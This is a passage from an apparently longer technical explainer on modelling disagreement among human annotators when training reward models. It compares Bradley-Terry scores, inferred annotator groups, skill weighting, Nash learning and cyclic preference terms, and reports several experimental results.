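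Pairwise comparisons can also reveal groups of annotators if there are only two groups. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that, with at least five items, the pairwise percentages almost always determine the scores in two Bradley-Terry groups and the size of each group. Five items give ten percentages for nine unknowns, while four items give only six percentages for seven unknowns. The proof assumes that the percentages are known exactly and that there really are two groups.

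*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies a common class of methods, which minimise a sum of losses over separate comparisons. It shows that without information about the annotators, these methods can't reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary, however much data there is. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines another difficulty, which is that when annotators have to pick an option, an even split may come from people who had no preference.

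Developers can avoid much of this problem by recording who made each comparison. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons from one person determine that person's weights. But the number required grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has a great many.

### Separate models for different groups

Chidambaram and colleagues train one language model for each group of annotators. Their method starts with a guess at the groups and estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each one. It then trains each group's model by direct preference optimisation, giving more weight to annotators who are more likely to belong to that group, and repeats both steps.

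An experiment published in 2026 simulated people with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each simulated person made one choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The table shows how often the resulting models predicted each personality's preferences.

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
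| Groups inferred from pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Groups inferred from choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Groups known in advance | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Using choices among three options improved the results for the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but they were still far below the results with known groups. Even when unlimited data would be enough to identify the groups, a practical method may not find them.

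The gain was even smaller in a test based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 simulated answers per person. Average accuracy was 73.5 percent with inferred groups and 73.0 percent with one model. The comparison also favoured the groups, because each country's result came from whichever model suited it best.

When the user's group is unknown, the method uses a single compromise model, trained to minimise the largest loss that any group suffers compared with having its own model. This reduced that loss from 3.18 to 1.73 in the opinion test. The compromise protects minorities, but a small group can have as much influence as a large one, and the result depends on how the method draws the groups. Real preferences probably vary continuously, and the method's result can also depend on its initial guess.

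An alternative that takes fewer resources is to keep one model but give each answer a spread as well as a mean, as in the normal random utility model. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on comparisons that Anthropic had collected under two sets of instructions, one asking for helpful answers and the other for harmless ones. They measured how often the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards.

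| Reward model trained on both kinds of comparison | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, judged by a low percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |

Adding a spread made the reward model worse until the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range. A more flexible version, used the same way, reduced the harmful share to 13.4 percent. But judging by the low end penalises every controversial answer, so it would work against information about the Pell Grant, which many users don't want and a few badly need.

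### Weighting annotators by skill

Another approach is to weight annotators by their estimated skill, as some models in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) do. In *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016), the annotators were computer programs that compared images of digits. The best reliability model did significantly better than a majority vote over about 370,000 comparisons, but a simpler reliability model did not.

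Those comparisons had right answers. When people disagree about values, CrowdBT can rate a minority as unreliable simply because they disagree with the majority. Suppose 80 percent of annotators consistently prefer blunt answers and 20 percent prefer tactful ones. CrowdBT would probably give the minority a reliability close to 0, as if they reversed every answer. A vote for tact would then count as evidence for bluntness, which is worse than ignoring the minority. Collecting more data would increase the model's confidence in the mistake.

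Requiring reliability to be at least one half would prevent the reversal, but the minority would still have almost no influence. Skill models are therefore safest for questions such as whether a program runs, where an expert could check the inferred skill against known answers.

### Nash learning

In 2024, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, which uses a preference model instead of a score for each answer. The preference model takes two answers together and predicts how often people would choose the first. The goal of training is a language model whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted language model. Raheja and Pochhi describe this as the equilibrium of a two-player game. Without a limit on training, the method gives the same result as a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*.

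With the five annotators, Nash learning always gives answer A, because a majority prefers A to each of the others. When majorities form a cycle, it randomizes among answers. In Condorcet's cyclic example with sixty voters, the equilibrium chooses *a* 60 percent of the time, *b* 25 percent and *c* 15 percent, although the Kemeny rule ranks *a* last.

The strongest argument for Nash learning is a guarantee proved by Gölz and colleagues. Nash learning's distortion equals the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, whichever pairs people compare and however tightly developers limit the training. The short proof is that Nash learning at least ties with the language model that has the highest average value, which limits how far its average value can fall below that model's.

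The main objection is that it follows bare majorities. If 51 percent of people slightly prefer one answer and 49 percent strongly prefer the only alternative, it always gives the first. It would leave out the Pell Grant for the same reason the reward model does. When it mixes answers, two people who ask the same question may get different ones. The guarantee also assumes that the method is given, or can learn, how often people prefer each answer to every other answer, which is far more information than one score per answer.

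### A score with a cyclic part

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the score and add a second term for cycles. The log-odds that people prefer answer i to answer j are

score(i) − score(j) + cyclic term(i, j)

In the simplest version, each answer also has a position on a circle, and the cyclic term is proportional to the sine of the angle from i to j. If three answers are evenly spaced around the circle, each beats the next. This is the same idea as the attack and exposure numbers in Chen and Joachims's model of games.

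An earlier model used the cyclic term alone. Huang and colleagues show that this model has trouble representing an answer that beats every member of a cycle. On a single circle this is impossible, because no position is less than half a turn behind each of three evenly spaced answers. Extra dimensions help, but any fixed number of them still fails for some cycles. With a separate score, an answer can beat the whole cycle if its score is high enough.

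On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models judge answers, the combined model did better than both Bradley-Terry and the purely cyclic model. The improvement was 1.23 percent when all three were built on Gemma-2B-it, a small language model. The combined model did particularly well on ties, which suggests that some of its advantage may come from something other than cycles.

Language models trained with the new method also did better on tests of their answers, winning 44.75 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after adjustment for length. But Huang and colleagues changed the training procedure as well as the preference model, so we can't tell from this figure how much the cyclic term contributed. The term also can't identify the cause of a cycle. If the cycle arises because annotators are each consistent but disagree with each other, separate scores for different groups might describe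 their preferences better.

### The case for a single score

The simplest argument for the Bradley-Terry model is that it needs less data. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, but the model estimates only 99 score differences. A reward model can also score a new answer without comparing it with all the others. The saving in data is greatest when few people have compared each pair, as is usual in training data.

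The scores can also put answers in the right order when the probabilities are wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores order answers by average benefit if the variation between people is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. That distribution can have almost any shape, including a normal one. More generally, if pooled preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and every pair is compared equally often, the fitted order agrees with the majority on every pair. This is because an answer that beats another by majority also does at least as well against every third answer, so it has more wins in total. However, reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

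When preferences don't have this structure, the Borda order may still be a reasonable compromise, as it arguably is for the five annotators. Distortion theory also gives Borda some support. Gölz and colleagues show that with Bradley-Terry choices and no limit on training, Borda's distortion stays below a fixed bound however many answers there are. In the older theory, where people always choose the answer they value more, it can be infinite.

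Direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to replace the simple model in every case. Inferring groups raised accuracy on the opinion polls by half a percentage point, and adding a cyclic term improved the benchmark score by about one percent. The alternatives have helped most where researchers knew or suspected a particular problem, such as two opposed groups or two conflicting sets of instructions.

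However, average accuracy can hide serious harm to a small group. If 5 percent of users need an answer that everyone else dislikes, a reward model can get all their choices wrong and still predict 95 percent of the choices between that answer and the alternatives. Developers who keep a single score can look for such cases by recording who made each comparison and checking the reward model's accuracy for each group. They can also have annotators compare each pair equally often, or reweight the comparisons afterwards, so that the choice of pairs doesn't accidentally determine the ranking.
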